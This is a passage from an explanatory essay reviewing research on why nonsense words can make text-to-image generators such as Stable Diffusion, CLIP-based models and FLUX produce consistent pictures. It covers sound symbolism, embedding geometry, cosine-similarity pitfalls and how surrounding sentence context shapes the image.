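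The data are too thin to support Fraser's further conclusion that being pronounceable does not help by itself. Fraser reasons that the random strings did not score significantly higher than the consonant strings. But the difference was 0.07, and with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.16. The upper end is as large as the gap Fraser credits to sound.

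### Kiki and bouba

Fraser's is a single-author study of one model from 2022. Peer-reviewed work on the same idea is older and makes a smaller claim. In a classic psychology experiment, people see a spiky shape and a round one and decide which is "kiki" and which is "bouba". An overwhelming majority call the spiky shape "kiki". *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion and CLIP show the same pattern.

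Alper and Averbuch-Elor invented 648 words. Half used letters that people associate with sharpness, as in "kitaki", and half used letters associated with roundness, as in "bodubo". Stable Diffusion drew each word from the prompt "a 3D rendering of a … shaped object". The researchers then took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and ten such as "plump", and subtracted the combined CLIP embedding of the round group from that of the sharp group to get a direction that runs from round to sharp. Each invented word's score is the cosine similarity between that direction and the average embedding of its pictures.

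The score put a pair of words, one of each kind, in the right order 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the invented words with the adjectives directly in CLIP, without generating pictures, gave 77%. People could see the effect too. When 100 volunteers matched pictures to the words "kiki" and "bouba", 73% of their answers were correct. With randomly chosen invented words, 75 other volunteers were right only 55% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in a model that allowed for differences between people and between questions.

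This is decent evidence that letters alone can nudge a picture towards spikes or curves. Alper and Averbuch-Elor conclude that the models learned the pattern from large-scale correlations between sounds and shapes in their training data. They leave open whether the models have only memorised which letters go with which shapes or have a deeper grasp of the sounds the letters stand for. A slight lean towards sharp edges, visible in averages over hundreds of words, is also a much weaker effect than a particular robot appearing at every seed.

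Later work further weakens the case for sound. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, tested two versions of CLIP with a method closer to the human experiment. They used pairs of drawings that connect the same points, one with curved lines and the other with straight lines, and counted a success only when CLIP matched both drawings to suitable words. CLIP succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives, but was mostly at chance with invented words, including ones built by Alper and Averbuch-Elor's recipe.

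The two findings are compatible. CLIP's text encoder may place "kitaki" slightly nearer to "spiky" because English words with those letters more often describe sharp things, but this effect may be too weak to help it match an unfamiliar drawing. A 2024 study by Iida and Funakura, which tried to repeat the 2023 experiment with Japanese models, is consistent with this explanation. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, it found no such effect, even though Japanese is rich in sound symbolism and its speakers showed the strongest kiki-bouba effect in a comparison of 25 languages. In Japanese, "p" is common in words for plump things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby), whereas the English recipe counts "p" as sharp. The models seem to pick up the spelling patterns of the language in their captions. The question is less settled for Stable Diffusion itself, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested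 only CLIP.

### Generators with a language model as encoder

Many generators released since Stable Diffusion 1.5 no longer depend on CLIP. According to *Follow the Flow* (2025), a study of how information moves between tokens, the FLUX generators mainly use T5, a language model from 2019, and SANA uses Gemma, one of Google's large language models. Unlike CLIP's text encoder, T5 and Gemma learned from text without pictures, and the link from words to images is learned later, when developers train the generator.

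As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of invented words on a generator whose text encoder is a large language model. Fraser lists FLUX, DALL-E 3 and T5-based systems among those still to be tested. The nearest evidence on newer image systems comes from Midjourney, whose internals are not public. Simonen and colleagues found that versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar pictures for the same unfamiliar prompt, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with related motifs. A word that consistently produces one picture may therefore stop doing so a version or two later.

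Research on text-only language models gives some reason to expect weaker effects of sound. Alper and Averbuch-Elor got mixed results when they ran their test on encoders trained only on text. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five large language models two Italian experiments that people had already done. In one, the models had to choose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism).

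A simple program called fastText, which represents a word by all its overlapping groups of letters, agreed with individual people's choices 66% of the time. The five language models ranged from 49% to 59%, and only one, trained mainly on Italian, beat chance. The language models did better when the choice was between two real words, reaching about 60%, compared with 58% for fastText.

Chen and colleagues suggest tokenisation as one cause. FastText uses every fragment of a word, while a language model gets a single split into tokens, which may not preserve the informative part. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is an Italian ending that means "little". It splits "silargloipe" into four pieces with no particular meaning. Another possible cause is training data, since four of the five models learned mostly from English. The experiment is therefore a poor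 guide to invented English words like "snudgeoid", and it had only 50 questions of each type. The models were also answering questions, whereas an image generator uses the encoder's internal vectors, which may carry information that never appears in an answer.

Invented words could also produce consistent pictures more often in newer systems for other reasons. A large language model has usually seen far more text than CLIP, in more languages, so it may recognise more invented words that happen to be real, such as "skogum". Some commercial services also have a language model rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator. If the language model turns "a snudgeoid" into a paragraph about a squat grey robot, the pictures will be consistent because of the rewriting. An experiment on such a service would need to record the rewritten prompt, or bypass the rewriting, to show how the encoder handles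 the word.

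## What it means for a nonsense word to be close to a real one

When an invented word keeps producing the same picture, the usual explanation is that the text encoder puts it close to a real word. Daras and Dimakis guessed that this was true of their bird phrase. But "close" is vague unless we specify which vectors to compare and how small the distance between them has to be.

### One vector for the prompt or one for each token

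CLIP's text encoder represents every prompt with 77 positions. The version in Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces a vector of 768 numbers for each position. "A cat on a sofa" takes up seven positions, including the start and end markers, and the software fills the other 70 by repeating the end marker. The per-token embeddings are the 77 vectors, 59,136 numbers in all. The pooled embedding is a single vector for the whole prompt, which CLIP computes from the first end marker.

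Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses all 77 per-token vectors. SDXL, a later version, uses both the per-token vectors and the pooled vector. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the per-token vectors steer separate regions of the picture, and the pooled vector is combined with the signal for the current noise level. Some newer generators hardly use CLIP's pooled vector. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing it with zeros showed it to be partly inactive in FLUX schnell and fully inactive in another generator, HiDream-Fast. In HiDream-Fast, a string could therefore be very close to "cat" in CLIP's pooled space without making a picture of a cat any more likely.

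A nonsense word can be unrelated to "cat" on its own and still produce a prompt that is close to the same prompt with "cat" in it. Suppose a prompt's pooled vector were just the sum of its token vectors, which is far simpler than what CLIP does. Let "cat" be (1, 0) and "thwif" be (0, 1), so that the two words have a cosine similarity of 0, and let the other words in "a … purring on a sofa" add up to (3, 3). The prompt with "cat" is then (4, 3) and the prompt with "thwif" is (3, 4), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.96.

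A prompt can also be far from "cat" and still produce a picture of one. Suppose "thwif" had the same vector as "cat", (1, 0), and appeared in a long description of a city street whose other words add up to (0, 7). The whole prompt would add up to (1, 7), and its cosine with "cat" would be only 0.14. A generator that processes the tokens separately could still draw a cat in the street.

Comparing words token by token also requires choosing which token to compare, since "cat" is one token and "thwif" is probably several. The last token is the natural choice because CLIP masks later positions, so only the last token's vector reflects the whole word. This masking also makes the vectors at "thwif" identical in "a thwif purring" and "a thwif with four doors", because the two phrases differ only after that word.

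Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, measured which of the 77 vectors matter most. They collected 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training picture almost exactly, overwrote some of the vectors with zeros, and compared the new picture with the old one. They used a copy-detection score on which anything above 0.5 counts as a copy.

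| Vectors set to zero | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|
| First end marker | 0.95 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| Padding | 0.07 |
| First end marker and padding | 0.04 |

The words' own vectors mattered much less than the padding. According to Kim and No, this is because CLIP's training directly adjusts only the end marker's vector, and the padding consists of near copies of it. *STEDiff* (2026) likewise reports that a single end marker was enough to produce similar pictures.

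Prompts that reproduce training pictures are unusual, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary prompts. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) averaged each token's vector over many sentences to remove the context, and found that giving the generator only these averages was enough for relatively simple prompts. For a nonsense word in a short prompt, then, closeness at the end marker is the better measure in early versions of Stable Diffusion, while in other generators the better measure may be closeness at the word itself.

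### The argument in four steps

The similarity explanation can be written as an argument:

1. The encoder gives every string a position.
2. Nearby positions produce similar pictures.
3. Some nonsense words have positions near that of a real word.
4. Therefore those nonsense words produce the real word's picture.

The conclusion follows only if "near" has the same meaning throughout the argument. The nonsense word must be near the real one in the vectors that the generator takes as input, and near enough for the pictures to stay similar. A small distance in CLIP's pooled space does not support the conclusion for a generator that does not use the pooled vector.

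CLIP's tokeniser can split any string into tokens, so every string gets a position in CLIP's embedding space. Having a position therefore cannot explain why one nonsense word produces cats and another produces nothing in particular.

### Whether nearby positions produce similar pictures

The best evidence for this step comes from an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Matsuhira and colleagues published in 2024. They took 1,000 common nouns that are easy to picture, formed 1,000 random pairs, and encoded each noun in the prompt "a photo of a …". For each pair, they mixed the two nouns' per-token embeddings:

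e = r · e_A + (1 − r) · e_B

The mixture lies halfway between the nouns at r = 0.5 and most of the way towards noun A at r = 0.9. Almost certainly, no text has exactly these vectors.

Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each mixture. The researchers used CLIP similarity to decide whether a picture showed a noun, with a cut-off of 0.15, which best separated matching from mismatched pairs. A noun counted as present if at least two of the ten pictures showed it. Two nouns counted as blended if at least two pictures showed both together.

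| Share of noun A in the mixture | Pairs where A appears | Pairs where B appears | Pairs with both in the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 27% | 26% |

At the midpoint, 62% of the 116 pairs counted as blended, and 86% had both nouns somewhere in their ten pictures. Over all the mixing ratios, the figures were 39% and 47%. A pair needed only two blended pictures in ten to count, which is a low threshold. When Matsuhira and colleagues required five, the share of blended pairs at the midpoint fell to 30%.

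The blends took different forms. From the midpoint between "calf" and "cave", Stable Diffusion drew a calf in a cave, a scene that could exist. From the midpoint between "armour" and "spider", it drew spiders with an armoured texture. For "candle" and "pool", the two nouns tended to appear in different pictures of the set.

So the generator draws recognisable things even at points that match no word, and the pictures change gradually as the point moves. The table also suggests that a fairly wide region around each noun produces pictures of it. With 30% of another noun mixed in, the main noun still appeared for every pair, while the other appeared for fewer than half. A nonsense word would therefore not need to match "cat" exactly to produce cats.

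The experiment tested only points on straight lines between common nouns, and a nonsense word may lie far from any such line. Matsuhira and colleagues acknowledge that abstract-looking pictures can trigger the detector, which would inflate the figures.

*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) finds the same tendency with real words, reporting that animals of similar size or colour, such as penguins and pandas, tend to have more similar text embeddings. When a prompt names two objects with similar embeddings, the objects are more likely to activate overlapping areas of the unfinished picture, and the generator mixes them up.

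But a text's similarity to a real word or name only loosely predicts what picture it will produce. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), which used 100 descriptions per character, the description closest to the character's name produced the right character in 26 cases, and the most distant produced it in 16. Distance also has an uneven effect in searches. Tran and Rossetto divided the change in a video search's ranking by the distance that an edit had moved the query. The ratio was highest for trivial edits such as a change of punctuation, so very small movements sometimes reordered the results a lot.

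### Why a high cosine can mean little

If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, the cosine of two unrelated texts would be close to 0. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), it would typically differ from 0 by about one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 0.04 for 512 dimensions. But trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so unrelated texts get a large positive cosine, and how large depends on the encoder.

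*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared every pair among 5,000 captions encoded with CLIP and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 and a minimum of 0.01. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports cosines of 0.70 to 0.90 between prompts. Picture embeddings form a separate cone from text embeddings, so a picture and its correct label may score only about 0.25, as *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) found. Two unrelated captions can therefore have a higher cosine than a cat photo and the word "cat" do.

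Let "cat" be the vector (1, 0, 2), "teapot" (0, 1, 2) and "thwif" (0.6, 0.8, 2), where all three share the third number because they are all texts. "Cat" and "teapot" have a cosine of 0.8, although they have nothing else in common. "Thwif" has a cosine of 0.92 with "cat" and 0.96 with "teapot". After subtracting the shared part (0, 0, 2) from each vector, "cat" and "teapot" have a cosine of 0, and "thwif" has 0.6 with "cat" and 0.8 with "teapot". "Thwif" is closer to "teapot" by both measures, so a report that gave only its cosine of 0.92 with "cat" would be misleading, because that number looks like strong evidence by itself.

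Training is not the only cause of the crowding. Liang and colleagues found an even narrower cone in networks with random weights, and they also found a cone when they fed in random token sequences instead of captions. A nonsense string can therefore have a fairly high cosine with every caption for reasons unrelated to its letters.

Part of the correction is knowing where the texts are centred. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, show that CLIP's captions lie on a thin shell whose centre is well away from zero. They define an item's conformity as its average cosine with everything else in a collection, and show that its cosine with the average vector predicts this almost perfectly (correlation 0.9998). Captions of common scenes lie closer to the average than captions of exotic ones. A string near the average would be close to thousands of words, so its closeness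 to "cat" would not be unusual. Fraser gives an example from a simpler kind of word embedding, where the item nearest to the centre of a list of 100 random words was the invented word "glorp".

A vector can also be near several specific concepts at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, model CLIP's embeddings as overlapping clusters, each with its own central direction. After removing the uneven spread of the space, they calculate how much of a given vector each cluster accounts for. A cluster's weight grows with exp(κ · c), where c is the vector's cosine with the cluster's centre and κ is larger for tighter clusters. Suppose two equally common clusters, for cats and owls, both have κ = 50, and a string's vector has cosines of 0.40 and 0.36 with their centres. The cat cluster gets about 7.4 times as much weight as the owl cluster, since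 exp(50 × 0.04) ≈ 7.4, so the string is 88% cat and 12% owl. If both cosines were 0.40, it would be half cat and half owl.

Yu and colleagues fitted their clusters to ordinary pictures and captions, so they did not test where nonsense strings fall. But Matsuhira and colleagues found that a vector midway between two concepts can produce either a blend of the two or a set in which some pictures show one concept and some the other. This could be one reason some invented words give inconsistent pictures.

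### Direct measurements of nonsense words

The premise that some nonsense words lie near a real word has the least direct evidence. *IPA-CLIP* (2023), an earlier paper by Matsuhira's group, plots CLIP's embeddings for "Bridge", for similar-sounding words and for invented words that sound like it. None of the invented words appear near "Bridge", not even "Pridge". The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it is weak evidence about any one word. Still, it counts against the idea that CLIP usually places a nonsense word near the real word a person would think of.

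Matsuhira and colleagues built a separate encoder for their 2024 experiment on nonwords. It learns to imitate CLIP's pooled embeddings for real words and to put a nonword between real words that sound like it, so "calve" should lie between "calf" and "cave". At first, "calve" always landed beside "calf", because "calf" was more frequent in the training captions. They retrained the encoder on 5,496 easily pictured nouns and noun phrases that appeared about equally often.

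The encoder produces a pooled vector, but Stable Diffusion takes per-token vectors, so the researchers also had to convert one to the other. Their method finds the nearest real words in the pooled space, writes the nonword's vector as a weighted sum of those words' vectors, and applies the same weights to their per-token vectors. If "calve" were half "calf" and half "cave", Stable Diffusion would get the halfway mixture from the blending experiment.

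The researchers tested 242 invented words that lay roughly midway between their two nearest nouns. With the most accurate conversion, which used 200 neighbours, 62% of them produced blends of those nouns. "Broin" mixed "brain" and "bone", and "blour" mixed "flower" and "flour". This shows that the picture depends on a word's position even when the word is invented. It does not show that ordinary CLIP would put "broin" near "brain", because the researchers designed their encoder to put it there.

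The older conversion method, a neural network with an error over 20 times as large, produced blends for 67% of the words. Matsuhira and colleagues noticed that its errors were comparable to their own method's mainly at the start and end markers, and suggested that these two positions decide which concepts appear. The start marker is unlikely to do so, because nothing comes before it and its vector is the same for every prompt. The end marker is more likely, which agrees with Kim and No's result.

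Better measurements exist for language models, which many newer generators use as text encoders. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gathered 10,000 English words that the language model Llama 2 splits into several tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them. They then classified each string as a word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours among strings they had already labelled. This did little better than guessing in the model's first few layers, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. So in the middle of the model, a nonword's nearest neighbours were usually other nonwords rather than real words.

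Language models can sometimes recover the intended word from a misspelling. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in words that are normally a single token. For about 40% of the misspelt words, the vocabulary entry closest to the last token's vector was the intended word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how models recover a word that is split into pieces. In the early layers, the last piece gathers a signal from the pieces before it, and a further step combines that signal with the piece's own vector. The researchers found this in twelve models from eight families. They tested words that also exist as single tokens, so the finding may not extend to rare words or to invented words with no whole form to recover.

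Spelling also affects the distance between whole words, but only moderately. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports a test of the Qwen3 text encoders on 1,561 words, names and invented words. When two strings differed by one edit, a search for the closest neighbours of one found the other only 21–26% of the time.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor worked in the other direction, asking which real word an invented word's pictures resemble. Their score multiplies the CLIP similarity between a real word and the average of the pictures by a spelling similarity, 1 − d/m, where d is the smallest number of letter edits that turns one word into the other and m is the length of the longer word. In their example, the score should match "donudo" with "doughnut". Here d is 5 and m is 8, so the spelling similarity is 0.375. The score is a sensible way to find a word that an invented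 one brings to mind, but it is a poor test of the similarity explanation, because the formula favours words with similar spelling whatever the pictures show.

None of these measurements covers "thwif" or the bird phrase. With an open encoder, a researcher could test a string directly and quickly. They would encode it in a plain prompt, rank a long list of real words by closeness, and check whether "cat" comes first by a clear margin, both at the end marker and at the word's last token. Matsuhira and colleagues' list of 26,143 words would be suitable. Generating pictures afterwards would test the prediction.

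### Closeness and its causes

The order of that test matters because the explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that "thwif" lies near "cat" is that the generator draws cats, then saying it draws cats because "thwif" is near "cat" just repeats the observation. An independent measurement of how close they are would remove the circularity, but it wouldn't explain why the encoder put "thwif" there.

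CLIP's training determines only indirectly how close a nonsense word is to a real one because, as *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out, it never directly sets the distance between two texts. Suppose two captions each have a cosine of 0.25 with the same picture, which is an angle of about 75.5 degrees. Given only those two angles, the captions' embeddings could be anywhere from 0 to 151 degrees apart. If distances between texts were constrained this weakly, a nonsense word's closeness to "cat" could be an accident.

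Herzog and Wang (2026) reply in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* that it is wrong to describe training as using only one anchor. They argue that each image has a similarity to many texts, and in a space of d dimensions, its similarities to d suitable texts determine its position. The distances between images then follow from the image–text similarities. The same algebra would work for captions, with images as the anchors.

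Herzog and Wang's argument is convincing for items that took part in training, but "thwif" presumably did not, so no picture directly shaped its embedding. The encoder computes its position from what it learned from other strings, so the cause has to lie in what "thwif" shares with them, such as subwords, a typical look or a word in another language. Each explanation predicts something different. For example, if a subword is responsible, then training a CLIP model without the captions that contain it should move the string away from "cat", and removing the same number of other captions should not.

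## What the rest of the sentence contributes

Most readers will fill the gap in "The ___ growled at the stranger who approached its owner" with "dog", since dogs growl, have owners and are wary of strangers. An image system receives the same clues. In one of their 2023 demonstrations, the Johns Hopkins and Duke researchers filled the gap with "dangerous think walt", and DALL-E 2 drew a dog.

*AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content* attributes the dog to the rest of the sentence, as the researchers did in their original explanation. This is plausible, but one prompt cannot confirm it. DALL-E 2 might have drawn a dog for "dangerous think walt" alone, or for the same sentence with any other words in place of that phrase.

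### Three prompts instead of one

A better test uses three prompts: the string alone, the string in its sentence, and the sentence without the string. For "thwif", these could be "a thwif", "a thwif purring on a sofa" and "a ___ purring on a sofa".

| String alone | String in its sentence | Sentence without the string | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | no cat | The string produces the cat |
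| no cat | cat | cat | The sentence produces the cat |
| no cat | cat | no cat | The cat needs both |
| cat | cat | cat | Either one is enough |
| cat | no cat | no cat | The sentence overrides the string |

If either one is enough, the prompt about a thwif with four doors and a number plate would show which is stronger.

Deleting the string leaves "a purring on a sofa", which is ungrammatical and might change the picture for that reason alone. Replacing it with "animal" adds a clue. The best replacement is probably another nonsense word that doesn't consistently produce a particular picture, such as one of Fraser's weaker consonant strings. It would be safer to test several of them, in case one influences the picture in an unnoticed way.

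Pictures also vary with the seed, so each entry in the table is a rate. Suppose "a thwif" gives 10 cats in 100 pictures, and "a nkblq" gives 2. The odds of a cat are then 1 to 9 with "thwif" and 1 to 49 with "nkblq", so "thwif" multiplies the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. Now suppose "a nkblq purring on a sofa" gives a cat half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. If "thwif" multiplies the odds by the same amount in this longer prompt, "a thwif purring on a sofa" should have odds of 5.4 to 1, or about 84 cats in 100.

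If the actual count were about 50, "thwif" would add nothing to the sentence, and if it were 99, the string and the sentence would reinforce each other. With the 16 pictures per prompt that Fraser used, chance could occasionally produce a gap as wide as that between 50% and 84%, but with 100 pictures it almost never would.

### What the string and the sentence can do separately

Fraser tested strings on their own, and a few, like "snudgeoid" and "wtxmtb", gave consistent pictures. The bird phrase that Daras and Dimakis found also works without a sentence around it. Most of Fraser's strings had much weaker effects, so if a string of that kind appears to mean "cat" in a longer prompt, the rest of the prompt is the first place to look for the cause.

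"Glucose" seems to need context to produce a cat. Somebody who types only that word should expect sugar, or perhaps a diagram of a molecule. But Cao's remark that "glucose" might not mean "cat" in other contexts is a prediction, and the news summary includes no picture generated from "glucose" alone to support it. DALL-E 2 also drew a cat for "gregory faced wright", three ordinary English words with no connection to cats.

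There is better evidence that a sentence can produce a picture of something it doesn't name. *Position* (2024), a paper on prompts that describe a thing indirectly, tested six image models on landmarks, food, clothing, buildings, art, festivals and logos. All six often drew the intended thing, and most could draw the general appearance of an igloo or calligraphy from a description that didn't use the word.

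Those prompts were written as riddles with one right answer, so they are easier than a sentence that happens to have a gap. Still, generators can fill in a missing word from context because of how they learn. If most training captions that mention growling and an owner belong to pictures of dogs, a generator will tend to draw a dog when a prompt contains those words, even if it leaves out "dog".

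Some developers now train models to infer an unnamed subject from the rest of the prompt. *UnifiedVisual* (2025), a method for building training data for models that both interpret and generate images, includes instructions that never name their target. For example, a request for "the animal known for its black-and-white fur and its love for bamboo" is paired with reasoning that the picture should show a panda. A system with this training should do better on sentences with a missing noun. Testing the prompt without the nonsense word is therefore a more important control in newer systems, because an experimenter who skips it may credit the word with a picture that the rest of the prompt produced.

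### Two ways for context to act

Even if the sentence turns out to be responsible, it could act in two different parts of the system.

One possibility is that the text encoder mixes the meaning of nearby words into the nonsense word's embedding. The embedding for "thwif" could become partly cat-like because "purring" is nearby, and the generator would then receive an embedding close in meaning to "cat".

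The vector for "thwif" may instead stay meaningless, and the generator may rely on the rest of the sentence. It receives separate vectors for "purring" and "sofa", and it draws what usually accompanies them.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having the encoder process the whole sentence, then generating a picture from the nonsense word's vector alone. If the picture shows a cat, the encoder mixed information from the other words into that vector.

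The effect of word order depends on the encoder. In "The ___ growled at the stranger who approached its owner", every clue comes after the gap. CLIP masks later positions, so it cannot encode the idea of a dog in the missing word's vector, and it combines the clues only in the later vectors and the end marker. T5, the main encoder in the FLUX.1 generators, uses the words on both sides, so it could encode a dog in that vector. CLIP could too if the clues came first, as in "Growling at the stranger who approached its owner, the ___ stood in the doorway".

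### How far meaning spreads between words

The most direct measurements of mixing in the encoder come from *Follow the Flow*, in which Kaplan, Toker and colleagues draw pictures from selected parts of a prompt. The encoder first processes the whole prompt and produces a vector h_i for each token. The researchers keep the vectors of the tokens they want to examine and overwrite the rest with vectors from a prompt that contains only padding:

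t_i = h_i if token i is in the chosen set, and p_i otherwise

The generator then draws from this altered list. The encoder processed the full prompt before the list was altered, so any information a word's vector gained from neighbouring words is still there and should appear in the picture.

The researchers used 1,053 prompts of 4 to 20 words from two standard test collections and generated five pictures per prompt. They examined 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives, some of them several words long. To identify what each picture showed, they used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Most of the results are for FLUX schnell.

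One or two tokens usually carry a word's meaning. T5's tokeniser splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector at "lic" produces a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector at "Gate" is enough to produce the whole bridge. The researchers found at least one such token for 89% of the items. When they overwrote the tokens that could not produce the item, about 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did, and the share of failures fell from 16.5% to 13%.

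The token that carries a word's meaning need not look meaningful. "Lic", for example, does not suggest a bird. A nonsense word's picture could likewise depend on one unremarkable fragment, and drawing from each fragment's vector separately would show which one.

To measure mixing between words, the researchers took pairs of items from the same prompt and drew the first item twice, once from its vectors in the full prompt and once with the item as the entire prompt. They counted meaning as having crossed over if the second item appeared only in the first picture. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. Some of these crossings are harmless, as when "old" affects "man" in "a portrait of an old man". Without pairs that belong together like this, the figure was 6.5%.

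The 11% figure is uncertain. On the cases that the researchers checked by hand, the judge's answers about crossings agreed with people's 81% of the time, and an error rate of about one in five is large next to 11%. The main result, that most words don't affect the others, probably still holds.

In exceptional cases, the rest of the prompt changes which meaning of a word is drawn. From "a pool by a table", FLUX draws a pool table, and it does the same when given only the vector for "pool" from that prompt. With "chair" in place of "table", the full prompt and the vector both give a swimming pool. In "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the zebra becomes a zebra crossing. "Runway" becomes a fashion runway when a businesswoman stands on it and an airport runway when a businessman does.

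Most of these errors involve words with more than one meaning. The researchers collected 110 prompts in which the context makes the meaning clear to a person but the system draws the wrong one, such as baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium". In 93% of them, the wrong meaning was already present in the word's vector, so the fault lay mostly in the encoder.

The researchers then replaced the misread word's vector with a clean one, made by encoding only the word and its modifiers ("standing zebra"). The share of misread prompts fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX dev, a related model. The starting figures are high because the researchers had selected prompts that go wrong, so these figures do not describe ordinary use.

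Once the repair had cleaned the vector for "bats", the generator usually drew the animals, even though "baseball" and "stadium" were still in the prompt. A word with a clear meaning mostly outweighed the words around it. This fits poorly with the "glucose" example, because "glucose" also has a clear meaning. If FLUX received a clean vector for it in a sentence about purring, the picture should show sugar more often than a cat, but nobody seems to have tested this.

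Other encoders gave somewhat different results. In SANA, which uses Gemma as its encoder, crossings appeared in 17.45% of pairs, always from earlier words to later ones. In "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affected "hat", but "hat" did not affect "baseball".

SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, was much harder to study this way. For 55% of the items, no single token produced a picture of the item. But the end marker alone gave a picture that matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the complete list of vectors. This agrees with Kim and No's results for an earlier version of Stable Diffusion.

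The researchers could not inspect vectors inside Nano-Banana, a commercial image model from Google, so they compared prompts. They replaced "baseball stadium" with "football stadium" and counted a leak if the animal appeared only in the football version. They found leaks in 26% of the 110 prompts, and in 42% of those where the ambiguous word came after the misleading clue. Of the published methods, this is the closest to the three-prompt test, and it requires only the ability to send prompts.

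### Pictures from words without a sentence

In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues removed the encoder's mixing altogether and measured how much worse the pictures became.

To get a context-free vector for "red" in "a red cube", researchers collected unrelated sentences containing "red", ran each through the encoder, and averaged the vectors at that word. Averaging tends to cancel the influence of the individual sentences. As a toy example, suppose the vector for "pool" is (4, 3) in a sentence about tables, (4, −2) in one about gardens and (4, −1) in one about chairs. The average is (4, 0), which keeps what "pool" contributes in every sentence without the part that depends on the surrounding words.

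They made three versions of these vectors:

- **Tokens only.** Each token gets its average over all kinds of sentences. T5 splits both "housework" and "workhouse" into "house" and "work", so the generator cannot tell them apart reliably.
- **Whole words.** For a word with several tokens, the average uses only sentences in which those tokens form that word. This matters often, because T5 splits about 32% of the words in one large collection of photo captions.
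- **Whole words in position.** The average also uses only sentences in which the word stands at the same place as in the prompt. A T5 or CLIP vector contains a trace of its position, and this version preserves it, so the generator can distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box".

Most of the sentences came from two caption collections. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write more sentences for tokens with fewer than ten examples and for words made up of several tokens.

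The test covered three recent generators: Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 Klein. Each drew the same prompts from full and from context-free vectors, and Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compared the pictures without knowing which was which. It could prefer either picture or find no clear difference. The non-inferiority rate is the share of comparisons in which it did not prefer the picture from the full vectors. These are the rates for whole words in position, on two sets of test prompts (DrawBench and GenEval) and a set of photo captions (MS-COCO):

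| Generator | DrawBench | GenEval | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 62.8% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 55.9% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 54.0% | 66.9% | 66.5% |

With tokens only, the rates ranged from 31% to 55%, so knowing which tokens form a word and where the word appears makes a large difference.

Spingarn and colleagues describe the context-free results as on par with the full ones, which slightly overstates how well they did. The fair comparison is with the reverse rate, the share of cases in which the judge did not prefer the context-free picture, which ranged from 72% to 97%. The difference was smaller when people judged the pictures than when Gemma-3 did. On 30 prompts from DrawBench, 25 volunteers found no significant advantage for either version 63% of the time, preferred the full version 20% of the time and preferred the context-free version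 16%. GenEval results were similar.

The three generators also differ more than the table suggests. GenEval's own scoring method checks for specific objects, colours and positions. Removing context lowered Stable Diffusion 3's score from 66.0 to 63.9 and left FLUX.1's practically unchanged (70.4 and 70.7), but lowered FLUX.2's from 82.3 to 71.3. On prompts with two objects, FLUX.2's score fell from 92.7 to 58.9. FLUX.2 is the newest of the three and the only one that encodes prompts with a large language model, Qwen3, so the small changes in the two older generators may not carry over to later ones.

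The non-inferiority rates also varied with the kind of prompt. They were 88% to 100% on GenEval prompts with a single object, 41.5% to 57% on long, detailed prompts from a separate collection, and lowest, at 24% to 37%, on DrawBench prompts that ask for lettering in the picture. Spingarn and colleagues connect the low rates for lettering to quotation marks, because an encoder gives "cat" in quotation marks a different vector from the plain word, and averaging removes the difference.

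All three generators are diffusion transformers, which process pieces of the picture and the text vectors in attention layers throughout. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use an older design, the U-Net, whose layers mainly process small neighbourhoods of the picture. With these two models, the context-free vectors failed almost completely on DrawBench, with success rates of 0.2% and 4%.

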